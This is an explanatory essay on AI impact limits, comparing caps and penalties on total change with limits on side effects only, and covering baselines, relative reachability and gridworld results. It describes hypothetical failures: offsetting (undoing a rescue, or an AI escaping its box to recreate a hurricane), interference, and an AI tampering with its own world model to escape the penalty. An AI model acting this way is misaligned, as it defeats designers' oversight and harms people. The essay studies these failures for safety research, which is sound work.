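# Limiting an AI agent's total change or only its side effects

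## What is the difference between limiting all change and limiting only side effects?

An AI agent chooses actions to achieve a goal that someone has written down. Written goals leave things out, so a capable agent can do great damage that its goal doesn't rule out. Impact limits are a family of proposed safeguards in which the designer restricts how much the agent may change while pursuing the goal, instead of trying to perfect the goal. Researchers differ over what the restriction should cover. One approach limits everything the agent changes, including the change its designer asked for. The other limits only side effects, which are the changes nobody asked for, and lets the requested change be as large as the task allows.

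The stock illustration is *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a 1797 poem by Goethe that most people know from the Mickey Mouse segment of Disney's *Fantasia* (1940). An apprentice who is tired of carrying water enchants a broom to do it for him. He does not know the spell to stop it, so the broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. When he splits the broom with an axe, both halves carry water and the flood rises twice as fast.

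Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, retold the film as a programming mistake. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the theory of AI safety, supposes that Mickey writes a scoring rule for the broom and a program that searches for actions with a high expected score. Mickey's first mistake is that the rule rewards a full cauldron and omits everything else he cares about, such as a dry floor. His second, subtler mistake is that the program maximises the *expected* score, even though the rule gives no extra points for extra buckets. If the program estimates a 99.9% chance that the cauldron is full and there are pails to spare, adding water still raises the expected score slightly, because the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean a little above the brim. A small, bounded request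 can therefore lead to open-ended action, so it does not by itself keep the agent's effects small.

Adding missing requirements to the goal, such as keeping the floor dry while filling the cauldron, prevents only the side effects the designer thinks of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but must also think of the electrical socket, the walls and everything else in the building. A goal that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so the agent will accept major disruption there for a tiny gain on the task. A general restriction on change would carry over from one task to another, because knocking over furniture is bad whatever the job. The paper also suggests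 that such a restriction would help even though it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, because the world already suits people fairly well and an arbitrary change is more likely to make it worse than better.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. Designers specify the task part reasonably well, since the task is why they built the agent. The environment part has to cover everything that should stay as it is, and most of the errors occur there. A limit on change is a rough substitute for the environment part.

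### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that determines which action, or mix of actions, an agent takes in each situation. The *proxy utility*, U, is the goal as written for the agent, which may differ from what the designer wants. The broom's proxy utility is a full cauldron.

To measure what an agent changed, we compare the actual state of the world with a reference state, called the *baseline*. A *deviation measure*, D, is a formula for how far the actual state is from the baseline. The simplest baseline is the world just before the agent started, but it is a poor one. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent that must keep the world close to its starting state will resist every source of change, including other people's actions. Most proposals therefore use a baseline in which the agent did nothing.

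Researchers define "nothing" in different ways. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal travelling down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a *null action*, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Neither choice is always safe. A robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it, and Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. For tasks like these, the designer needs a known safe behaviour to compare against, which can be hard to find.

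*Total change* is everything that differs from the baseline because of the agent. The *intended effect* is the change the designer asked for and the consequences the designer wants from it. A *side effect* is any other change the agent causes. For the broom, the full cauldron and the apprentice's hour of rest are intended, and the flood is a side effect.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples. In the first, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, an agent has to make an omelette. Both agents break something irreversibly, so irreversibility doesn't distinguish the two cases. The broken vase is a side effect because the first agent could have reached B without breaking it by taking a little longer, whereas the second agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

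A side effect may be welcome, and Amodei and colleagues note that there is no need to avoid one that everybody likes. An intended effect may be disastrous if the designer asked for the wrong thing. Limiting total change gives some protection against such a disaster, while limiting only side effects gives none.

A limit on total change applies to all of D, while a limit on side effects applies only to what remains of D after a person or a program has removed the intended part. Removing that part leaves room for large useful results, but it can also introduce errors, and there is disagreement about how much a designer must know about human values to do it well. According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests agents for side effects in a simulated environment, even a full account of what an agent's effects *are* would require theories of causality and moral responsibility. The paper instead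 uses a baseline and a deviation measure that match human intuition in that one environment.

### Penalties and caps

A designer can impose either kind of limit as a penalty or a cap. With an *impact penalty*, the agent maximises U − λD, where λ sets how much each unit of measured change is penalised. With an *impact cap*, the agent maximises U subject to D ≤ B, where B is the most change the designer will allow. Amodei and colleagues mention both, calling the cap a limited "budget" of impact. Most published proposals use penalties.

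A penalty alone does not set a maximum on change. If U can grow without bound, a large enough gain will outweigh the penalty for any amount of change. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore require a bounded goal, one where a score near the top is not too hard to reach, while the penalty can grow without limit. Bounding the goal makes the penalty act as a cap on change. If U runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing counts as zero change, any plan with D above 1/λ scores less than zero, which is worse than doing nothing, so the agent never picks it.

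Outside that case, the two forms can lead to different choices. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general argument for deep learning, where engineers often have to meet a fixed requirement while training a model. They do not discuss agents' impact on the world, but the same mathematics applies, since D is another quantity to keep below a level. Their smallest example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is x = arcsin ε. Replacing the requirement with a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the requirement. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which meets the requirement by more than necessary and gives the worst possible value of cos x. No choice of c gives arcsin ε.

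Even where a suitable coefficient exists, someone has to search for it, because a coefficient sets how the requirement is weighed against the goal and only indirectly determines the resulting level. In a test that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, it took seven full training runs to find a coefficient that left a network with about half its parameters. They also raise a concern about accountability, since raising the limit B is a visible decision to allow more change, while lowering the coefficient λ has the same result but can pass for routine tuning. One remedy is to adjust the coefficient automatically, raising it while the requirement is unmet and lowering it when there is slack. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a fixed penalty may suit a soft preference, but they object to using one for requirements that are supposed to be non-negotiable.

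When an agent is acting in the world, a badly chosen λ can cause harm beyond a wasted training run. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the natural procedure, which is to start with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing and reduce it until the agent completes the task. This works if some range of settings lies between "safe and useless" and "useful and harmful", and if the designer can tell when the agent has left that range. The designer may not be able to tell, because the agent may foresee some long-term effects that the people watching it can't see.

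Krakovna and colleagues favor penalties because they find constraints too inflexible as a general rule. A constraint that forbids the agent from ever making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette, however high the reward. Under a penalty, the agent breaks the eggs because the reward for an omelette is large, and walks around the vase because the shortcut saves only a moment. The objection to constraints is sound for a cap of zero on an all-or-nothing measure, but weaker for a graded measure with a cap B above zero, which can allow a few broken eggs. However, a cap that allows three broken eggs also allows a broken vase of the same measured size. A penalty protects the vase only while the shortcut is worth little, and under either method the agent has not been told which breakage was intended.

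### What a limit can apply to

So far D has measured the state of things in the world, such as floors, vases and eggs. A designer can also limit the agent's power, meaning what it is able to do next. Amodei and colleagues would prefer their cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it will never use the water there. Only the bucket has been added to the room, so a measure of change in the electronics' condition is zero, but a measure of the robot's power has gone up. Naiff and Goel call measures of power *indexical* because they depend on what one particular agent can reach.

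The designer can instead limit behaviour, by restricting how far the agent's choice of actions may depart from a *base policy*, a trusted way of behaving such as imitating people. The *quantilizer*, a design by Jessica Taylor at MIRI, picks at random from the best fraction q of a base policy's actions, ranked by proxy utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, gives the example of an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. To limit this agent's behaviour, the designer only needs to know how likely a human trader would be to place the same orders, and doesn't have to measure the state of the market.

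How far an agent departs from human behaviour, how much it changes and how much power it gains can vary separately. An agent that closely imitates a team of busy surgeons stays within a limit on behaviour but changes a great deal. One that copies a list of passwords changes almost nothing but gains a lot of power. One that types with an odd rhythm departs from human behaviour without any effect. Like a limit on total change, a limit on behaviour works without anyone sorting outcomes into intended and unintended.

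### An invented example with three plans

Suppose a hospital gives a medical agent the proxy utility "number of patients treated". Each patient treated counts as one unit of intended change. Side effects, such as diverting medicine from other hospitals, are measured on the same scale. The agent can do nothing or follow one of three plans.

| Plan | Patients treated | Intended change | Side effects | Total change |
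|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| C | 110 | 110 | 60 | 170 |

With no cap, the agent takes plan C because it treats the most patients, 110. With a cap of 20 on total change, only plan A is allowed. With a cap of 10 on side effects, plans A and B are both allowed, and the agent takes B because it treats more patients.

With a penalty on total change, if doing nothing scores 0, the agent chooses plan C when λ is below about 0.15, plan B from there up to about 0.95, and no plan above that. It never chooses plan A, because A causes 1.1 units of change per patient and B only 1.05, so any λ low enough for A to score above 0 gives B a higher score. A designer who wants the small plan has to use a cap instead.

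Suppose the measure wrongly counts 50 of plan C's 60 units of side effects as intended, perhaps because it treats any movement of medicine towards patients as part of the treatment. Plan C's measured side effects fall to 10, which just meets the cap on side effects, so the agent chooses plan C. The plan's real side effects are still 60, six times what the designer meant to allow. The mistake makes no difference under the cap on total change, because plan C's total is 170 units however those 50 are classified, and the agent still chooses plan A.

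The cap on total change therefore holds side effects to 20 at most, because they are part of the total. The cap on side effects holds them to 10 plus whatever the measure misclassifies, which the cap does not limit. The firmer guarantee means that the hospital treats 90 fewer patients under plan A than under plan B, even if the classification would have been flawless. But it also limits the harm if the treatment itself turns out to be harmful, since plan A would have hurt 10 people and plan B 100.

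A looser cap on total change recovers some of the benefit. With a cap of 110, the agent takes plan B, and plan C is still ruled out. But the guarantee loosens by the same amount. If plan B became unavailable, a plan that treated 40 patients and caused 70 units of side effects would pass. Measurement errors can also defeat a cap on total change, since change that the measure misses counts towards neither cap. However, the measure would have to miss 150 of plan C's 170 units for the plan to pass the total-change cap of 20, while missing only 50 units of side effects would let it pass the side-effects cap.

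## How could the total change an agent makes be measured and capped?

In the hospital example, each plan's total change was given, but in practice somebody has to define total change for the whole world. Armstrong and Levinstein made the most detailed attempt, which grew out of Armstrong's blog post *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a different definition and found many of the faults in both.

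### Comparing a world with the AI and a world without it

Armstrong and Levinstein write X for the event that the start signal gets through the gas and the AI turns on, and ¬X for the event that the gas blocks the signal. The AI maximises u − μR, where R measures the difference between the world given X and the world given ¬X. This is the previous section's U − λD in different notation, and the rest of this section uses U, λ and D.

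The designers built the AI to use it, so they will want X to be almost certain. They can make it so without changing what the world would look like given ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is running. Otherwise, people's reaction to the news would count as a difference between the two worlds before the AI had decided anything.

The comparison can fail because an engineer who finds that the AI hasn't started will probably try again, as Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote. The world given ¬X then contains the same AI doing the same things slightly later, so the measured difference is small however destructive those things are. A similar problem arises with two AIs if each would do the whole job should the other fail, because each can correctly estimate that its own absence would change almost nothing. Armstrong and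 Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch for one problem and would prefer a proof that there are no more such problems.

### Describing the world with a very long list of variables

Whatever the AI does, a world where it runs differs at the level of atoms from a world where it doesn't. A complete description of a world specifies whether the AI is running, so every world has zero probability under one of these two conditions. The KL divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is therefore infinite.

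Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a list of variables and ignore everything else. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions more. Two worlds with the same value on every variable belong to the same cell. Writing V_w for the list of values in world w, they define

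D = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

which is the largest difference that the AI's being on makes to the probability of any cell.

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only needs to estimate their probabilities. The variables also don't have to describe things people care about, and Io is an example. They are there to detect large changes, and the hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing at least one of them. Designers should leave out variables that depend directly on X, such as the AI's own electricity use. They can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

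The formula can give a low D to an AI that controls most of the list, and this weakness gets worse as the list gets longer. Suppose the list has 1,000 variables, each high or low with even odds and independent of the rest. That makes 2^1000 equally likely cells, each with a probability of about 10^−301. If the AI forces 990 of the variables to be high, only 1,024 cells remain possible, each with a probability of about 0.001. D is then about 0.001, even though the AI controls 99% of the list.

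*The mathematics of reduced impact* has a formula that avoids this, because it adds up the differences over all the cells. Naiff and Goel restate the idea in yet another way, as the expected size of the largest gap in any single variable between the actual world and the baseline. The three formulas give very different answers in the 1,000-variable example, with high counted as 1 and low as 0:

| Formula for D | AI acts but forces nothing | AI forces 1 variable | AI forces 990 variables |
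|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in any cell's probability (Armstrong and Levinstein) | 0 | under 10^−300 | 0.001 |
| Sum of the differences over all cells (*The mathematics of reduced impact*) | 0 | 1 | just under 2 |
| Expected largest gap in any one variable (Naiff and Goel) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

The last row assumes that any act causes the chance variables to be redrawn. Some variable will then almost certainly come out differently, so D reaches its maximum before the AI has done anything significant. *The mathematics of reduced impact* warns against this with the example of a hurricane. If I suspect that switching on the AI will move a hurricane, but have no idea where, I expect a large difference between the two worlds even though no particular place has become more likely to be hit. The AI should therefore estimate the two probabilities before subtracting one from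 the other.

Subtracting in that order also deals with some accidents. Suppose an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and so votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein want the breakfast to count as low impact, because many minor things could have swung an election that close. It does if the AI had no way of knowing which candidate the apricots would favor.

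### Asking how much it matters that the AI came on

Another test in the same paper does without cells. It starts from the observation that if a powerful AI is loose in the world, its goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future. Conversely, if the AI has little impact, learning that somebody switched it on should tell you little. Armstrong and Levinstein take a large set of utility functions, meant to include roughly everything people might care about, and a large stock of other facts about the world. They then define

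D = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|,

where u′ is one of the utility functions and S is any selection of the facts. D is small only if learning X makes little difference to the expected value of every function, whatever else one knows.

This test uses a little knowledge of human values, although a limit on total change is supposed to use none. The designer has to include the right utility function in the set but doesn't have to identify it. Because D is a maximum, adding wrong functions can only make the AI more cautious. Too many would stop it from doing anything, so the designer has to remove functions that depend directly on X.

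Armstrong and Levinstein also consider treating low impact as undetectability. If somebody lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, so that all of today's evidence can't settle whether they existed, they probably had very little impact. To turn this into a number, take all the information in the world at some later time, say 50 years on, and reveal it at random bit by bit to an ideal observer. The measure is the fraction the observer needs before one hypothesis, AI on or AI off, is ten times as well supported as the other. An AI that has reorganised the world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny fraction is enough. (The penalty should therefore rise as the fraction falls. The printed formula uses the fraction itself as the penalty, which would reward the AI for being conspicuous.)

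### Yudkowsky's distance between outcomes

Yudkowsky's definition doesn't need a list. The designer fixes one policy that counts as doing nothing. For any other policy π, the agent estimates how far the resulting outcome lies from the outcome of doing nothing and averages over its uncertainty:

D(π) = E[d(outcome of π, outcome of doing nothing)].

The distance d could be the total displacement of all atoms. This definition would have to carry over to other ways of modelling the world. Otherwise, the penalty would drop to zero if the AI concluded that the world is made of quarks rather than atoms.

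Yudkowsky hoped that "few effects" would turn out to be a simpler idea than "no bad effects", with a core that somebody could write down or that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. Which effects are bad, and which variables are important, depends on human values, which are complicated and fragile when anyone tries to write them down. A list of forbidden effects also goes out of date when the AI learns to do something nobody thought to forbid. But if the task is to paint all cars pink, a plan that uses self-replicating machines, which go on replicating after the last car is done, makes far more change than the job needs, and you can see that without a theory of what is good. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have found the simple core, and most of his work on the subject consists of reasons why the obvious candidates fail.

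The most obvious measure, counting the variables that the AI affects, fails as a basis for a penalty. Every act, even switching a transistor, slightly affects everything that light from it can ever reach, so all plans get the same maximum penalty. Subtracting the same amount from every plan's score doesn't change which plan scores best, so the AI behaves as if it had no penalty.

Testing might not reveal this. An AI of modest ability may have a small model of the world in which its actions affect only a few things, so the penalty works as intended. As the AI learns more physics, the count rises to the maximum for every plan and the penalty no longer restrains it, perhaps when it is already too capable for anyone to shut down.

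A distance is better than a count because it distinguishes large effects from small ones, but physical size is a poor guide to what matters. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that works out that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly to one side, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human being would displace far less mass, so an AI that minimised this distance would rather kill everyone than leave the orbits disturbed. To avoid this, the designer has to specify which changes matter to people, which sacrifices some of the simplicity Yudkowsky hoped for.

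### Chaos, foresight and a frozen world

Weather is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences soon grow into large ones. If any act will rearrange next year's storms, the expected distance for the atmosphere is already close to its maximum, and causing a hurricane on purpose adds little to it. The natural fix is to count only the effects the AI can foresee, and subtracting estimated probabilities does this.

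Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued over this repair in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that answers a question with "YES". Seeing the answer makes the user sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can, to return the world to its baseline. Undoing consequences like this is called offsetting, and some published penalties encourage it. Christiano replied that a sneeze may be causally connected to a hurricane without changing its probability, because so many other random events affect the weather. I think Christiano is right about sneezes, but some long chains of events are foreseeable. A one-word answer might complete a proof that physicists need for a new source of energy, and an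 AI that understood physics and economics could foresee that. The repair therefore protects least against offsetting by the most capable AIs, because they foresee the most.

It can also miss harms that the AI can't predict, or can't predict in detail. An AI could release a poison without knowing who will be hurt, and each person's chance of dying would barely change. A variable for the total number of deaths would catch this case, because the AI can predict the total without knowing who will die. No variable catches a harm that the AI doesn't foresee at all. Worse, Naiff and Goel point out that the AI has a reason to tamper with its own model of the world, since D is calculated from that model. An AI that came to believe its plans were harmless could carry them out without penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein raise the same worry about an AI that modifies the part of itself that estimates probabilities.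 They note that an AI committed to low impact should want its later versions to share the commitment, but they don't find this fully reassuring.

A penalty can also be lowest for an outcome nobody wants. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that freezes everything into stasis. A penalty based on expected distance can reward this. Suppose a temperature varies at random around an average, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Once the AI has disturbed the weather, the actual and baseline temperatures are two independent draws, which differ by about 1.13σ on average. If the AI instead holds the temperature at its average, the expected difference falls to about 0.80σ. An AI that has to act at all can therefore lower its penalty by holding the weather still, and the same goes for anything else that varies by chance. Subtracting probabilities avoids this problem because a fixed temperature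 has a very different distribution from one that varies.

Yudkowsky expected that even with the coarse list of variables, an AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the course it would have taken without the AI. Christiano answered that the AI can always do nothing. If U is bounded, the penalty acts as a cap, so the designer only needs a measure that reliably penalizes massive nanotechnology by at least as much as the AI could gain in U. This is a good answer as long as doing nothing incurs no penalty and the measure detects the nanotechnology.

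Making the penalty enormous for extreme outcomes isn't a safe way to meet that condition. Yudkowsky described a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with this penalty would have spent all its effort making vanishingly unlikely disasters even less likely.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Even with a good D, the designers still have to choose λ. Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider it especially safe to start with a high λ and lower it gradually. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous.

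*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) works out when this can happen. (TurnTrout is the pen name of AI safety researcher Alex Turner.) The analysis assumes a finite set of plans, each with a known score U and a known impact D. As λ falls, the agent switches from one plan to a higher-scoring one when λ equals the extra score divided by the extra impact.

In TurnTrout's example the score is money and the impact is time. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, tending a garden pays $15 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours. Here λ is the value of an hour in dollars. The agent does nothing when λ is above $20 and starts to mow when λ falls just below $20. It switches to the newspaper route when λ falls below about $8.33, not at the route's average of $11.25 an hour, because the three extra hours bring in only $25 more than mowing. It never tends the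 garden, because mowing pays more for the same time. The thresholds of 0.95 and 0.15 in the hospital example follow from the same rule.

For any set of plans, a large enough λ makes the agent pick the best of the plans with the least impact, which normally means doing nothing, while a small enough λ makes it pick the highest-scoring plan regardless of impact, as an ordinary maximiser would. The penalty is useful only between these extremes, and the designer needs to know how wide that middle range is.

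TurnTrout gives a condition under which the range of λ that allows a reasonable plan but no catastrophic one is wide enough to find. Suppose that U runs from 0 to 1, that every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and that the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in score. If we set the largest impact of a reasonable plan at 1, the agent finds a reasonable plan by the time λ falls to 0.3, and no catastrophic plan can win until λ falls to 0.1. A designer who lowers λ by 10% at a time can't jump over that gap. If catastrophes have only three times the impact, the two bounds cross and the theorem no longer guarantees a gap.

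A cap gives a simpler guarantee, and the designer can work out its margin without knowing the plans' scores. With the same numbers, any cap B from 1 up to just under 10 allows the reasonable plans and rules out the catastrophes, so the guaranteed margin is tenfold, compared with threefold for a penalty. TurnTrout still prefers penalties, partly because their actual margin tends to be wider than the guaranteed one. For example, suppose the only plans besides doing nothing are a reasonable one with a score of 0.7 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophic one with a score of 1 and an impact of 10. The agent then takes the reasonable plan for every λ between 0.033 and 0.7, a 21-fold range.

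In both cases the margin is a ratio, so the designer can't use it to choose a starting limit. A limit of 1 is meaningless until someone fixes the unit. TurnTrout suggests starting with a limit equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time.

The analysis also assumes that D is far larger for catastrophes than for useful work, but most of the faults described earlier can make that assumption false. When every plan has the maximum D, the ratio is 1 and no choice of λ or B separates the plans. Summing over cells helps a little, but in the 1,000-variable example, a useful plan that fixes a single variable has a D of 1, and no catastrophe can have a D above 2.

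The ratio can also be too small because the useful plan itself changes a lot. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this the central failure of tuning the penalty. If an AI visibly does anything, people may report and discuss it, and the news might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. The AI can predict some of this, so it may have no option between doing nothing and having a large impact. They therefore looked for ways to exclude the designer's intended result from the measure.

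## How do published side-effect penalties work, and what do they limit?

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general instead of listing everything an agent must leave alone. They also proposed a test for such a penalty. Researchers would give an agent a simple job, such as moving a block, in a room full of vases. They would rearrange the vases for each attempt and see whether the agent learns to avoid them without being told to.

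Researchers have since published several penalties for side effects, but most of these penalties apply to change of every kind. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, noted that most approaches at the time aimed for low impact overall, compared with a baseline where the agent does nothing. In the version by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives at each step

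r − λ·d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward and d is the deviation of the actual state s from the baseline state s′. This is U − λD again, with one payment per step, and nothing in it marks the changes that the designer asked for. The agent pays for the eggs in the omelette as well as for the vase, so the result depends on the size of the rewards.

Suppose an omelette earns 50 points and requires breaking one egg, which adds 0.5 to the measured change. Knocking over a vase on the way to the stove saves 2 points' worth of time and raises the measured change to 0.75. For any penalty strength λ between 8 and 100, the agent makes the omelette and walks around the vase. Below 8 it breaks the vase, and above 100 it doesn't cook. If breaking the vase gained 60 points instead of 2, the agent would spare the vase only if λ were above 240, and at that strength it wouldn't make the omelette either.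 These penalties limit total change, and they separate intended effects from side effects only when avoiding the side effects loses few points compared with what the task is worth.

### Three baselines

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with this baseline using a conveyor-belt restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats it when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, the world differs from its starting state, and the agent is penalized as if it had destroyed the sushi. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it. This is *interference*, which means stopping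 changes that other people or natural processes would have made.

The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is moving along a belt and will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. After the rescue, the vase is whole in the actual world but broken in the baseline world. If the measure registers that difference, the agent is penalised at every step until the episode ends. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks, the two worlds match again and the penalty stops. The agent keeps the 50 points it earned for lifting the vase, so putting it back scores higher than leaving it safe, however small λ is.

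This is the offsetting that Yudkowsky worried about, and here it can happen without chaotic weather or superhuman foresight. In the hospital example, the agent would have the same incentive to make patients ill again once their treatment had counted towards its score.

The *stepwise inaction baseline* comes from Alex Turner's work on a related penalty, attainable utility preservation. It is the world that would exist if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing. One step after the rescue, the vase is safe in both worlds, so the agent has nothing to offset. The penalty counts each change once, when the agent makes it.

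However, this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building. Doing nothing can't save the vase once it is falling, so the baseline also includes the broken vase when it lands, and the agent is never penalized for breaking it. The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*. The agent simulates doing nothing for many steps from both the actual state and the baseline state, then compares the two futures. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

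*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where rollouts don't prevent a side effect. An agent has to leave a house and go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized at that step. One step later, the baseline is a world where the door stays open and the vase breaks, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door would take time, so the agent leaves it open and the vase breaks. Under the inaction baseline, where the agent never opens the door, the penalty for the broken vase would continue, giving the agent a reason to close the door.

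Closing the door is also offsetting, since it undoes something the agent did earlier. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the task's purpose. Opening the door was only a way to get to the shop, so the agent should undo its effects. Saving the vase on the belt was the whole purpose of the task, so the agent should not undo that. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise baseline encourages neither, because neither baseline contains information about the task's purpose.

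Under both inaction baselines, an agent is also not penalized for any damage that would have happened if it had done nothing. For example, under the stepwise baseline, an agent driving a car on a winding road could spill coffee on the seats without penalty, because the car would have crashed and spilled the coffee anyway if the agent had done nothing.

### Relative reachability

The designer also has to choose the deviation measure. An obvious candidate is how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. Let R(s; x) be the *reachability* of state x from state s. If the fastest route takes N steps, R(s; x) = γ^N, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If outcomes are random, R is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves. If γ is exactly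 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the probability of ever reaching x.

*Unreachability* is then 1 − R(s; s′). It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. If the agent has to break an egg for its task, that alone incurs the full penalty, and breaking everything else adds nothing to it.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, takes every possible state into account:

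d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

For each state x, the formula compares how easily the agent could reach x from the baseline with how easily it can reach x now. The average loss across states is d, with any gain counted as zero. So d measures the options that the agent has destroyed, and changes that leave every state as reachable as before add nothing to it.

Krakovna and colleagues work through a room with two vases and an agent whose task is to do nothing. With γ = 1, suppose that both vases are intact in the baseline and that the agent has broken vase 1:

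| State x | Reachability from the baseline | Reachability now | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vases intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both vases broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average loss, d, is 0.5. If the agent also breaks vase 2, it can reach only one of the four states, and d rises to 0.75. Relative reachability therefore gives a larger accident a larger penalty, whereas unreachability would be 1 in both cases.

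It doesn't distinguish them by much, though. Each broken object halves the number of states that remain reachable, so breaking k objects gives d = 1 − 1/2^k. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore barely twice the penalty for breaking one. Each object the agent has to break for its task also reduces the penalty added by the next one. The omelette example used these figures, with 0.5 for the egg and another 0.25 for the vase. If the omelette needs three eggs, breaking them gives d = 0.875, and breaking the vase adds only 0.0625. The range of λ that gives an omelette and an intact vase then shrinks from between 8 and 100 to between 32 and about 57, and with four eggs no value of λ gives both.

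Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, and perhaps learning the weights from human feedback, because people care far more about reaching some states than others. Heavier weights on the states with an intact vase would widen the range again. But the designer would then supply some of the knowledge of human values that a general measure of change was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The gridworld experiments

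Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in *gridworlds*, small simulated environments made of squares. Besides the sushi restaurant and the vase on the belt, they used an environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where nobody can move it again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Both routes are irreversible in the strict sense, because even on the longer route, the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box after pushing it back.

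The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. Each environment had a hidden performance score that reflected what the designer wanted, including safety. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300, kept the one with the best hidden score and averaged the results over 20 runs. In the table, the desired behavior scores 1 and the undesired behavior scores 0. The table shows the discounted version of each penalty, with γ = 0.99, and relative reachability counts only losses.

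| Penalty | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction baseline | near 1 | near 1 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, starting-state baseline | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction baseline | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

The failures match the derivations. One other version of relative reachability, the inaction baseline with γ = 1, also did well everywhere. Lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so with γ = 1 it incurs no penalty and leaves the agent nothing to offset. But this version ignores any mess the agent could clean up in principle, even if it never does.

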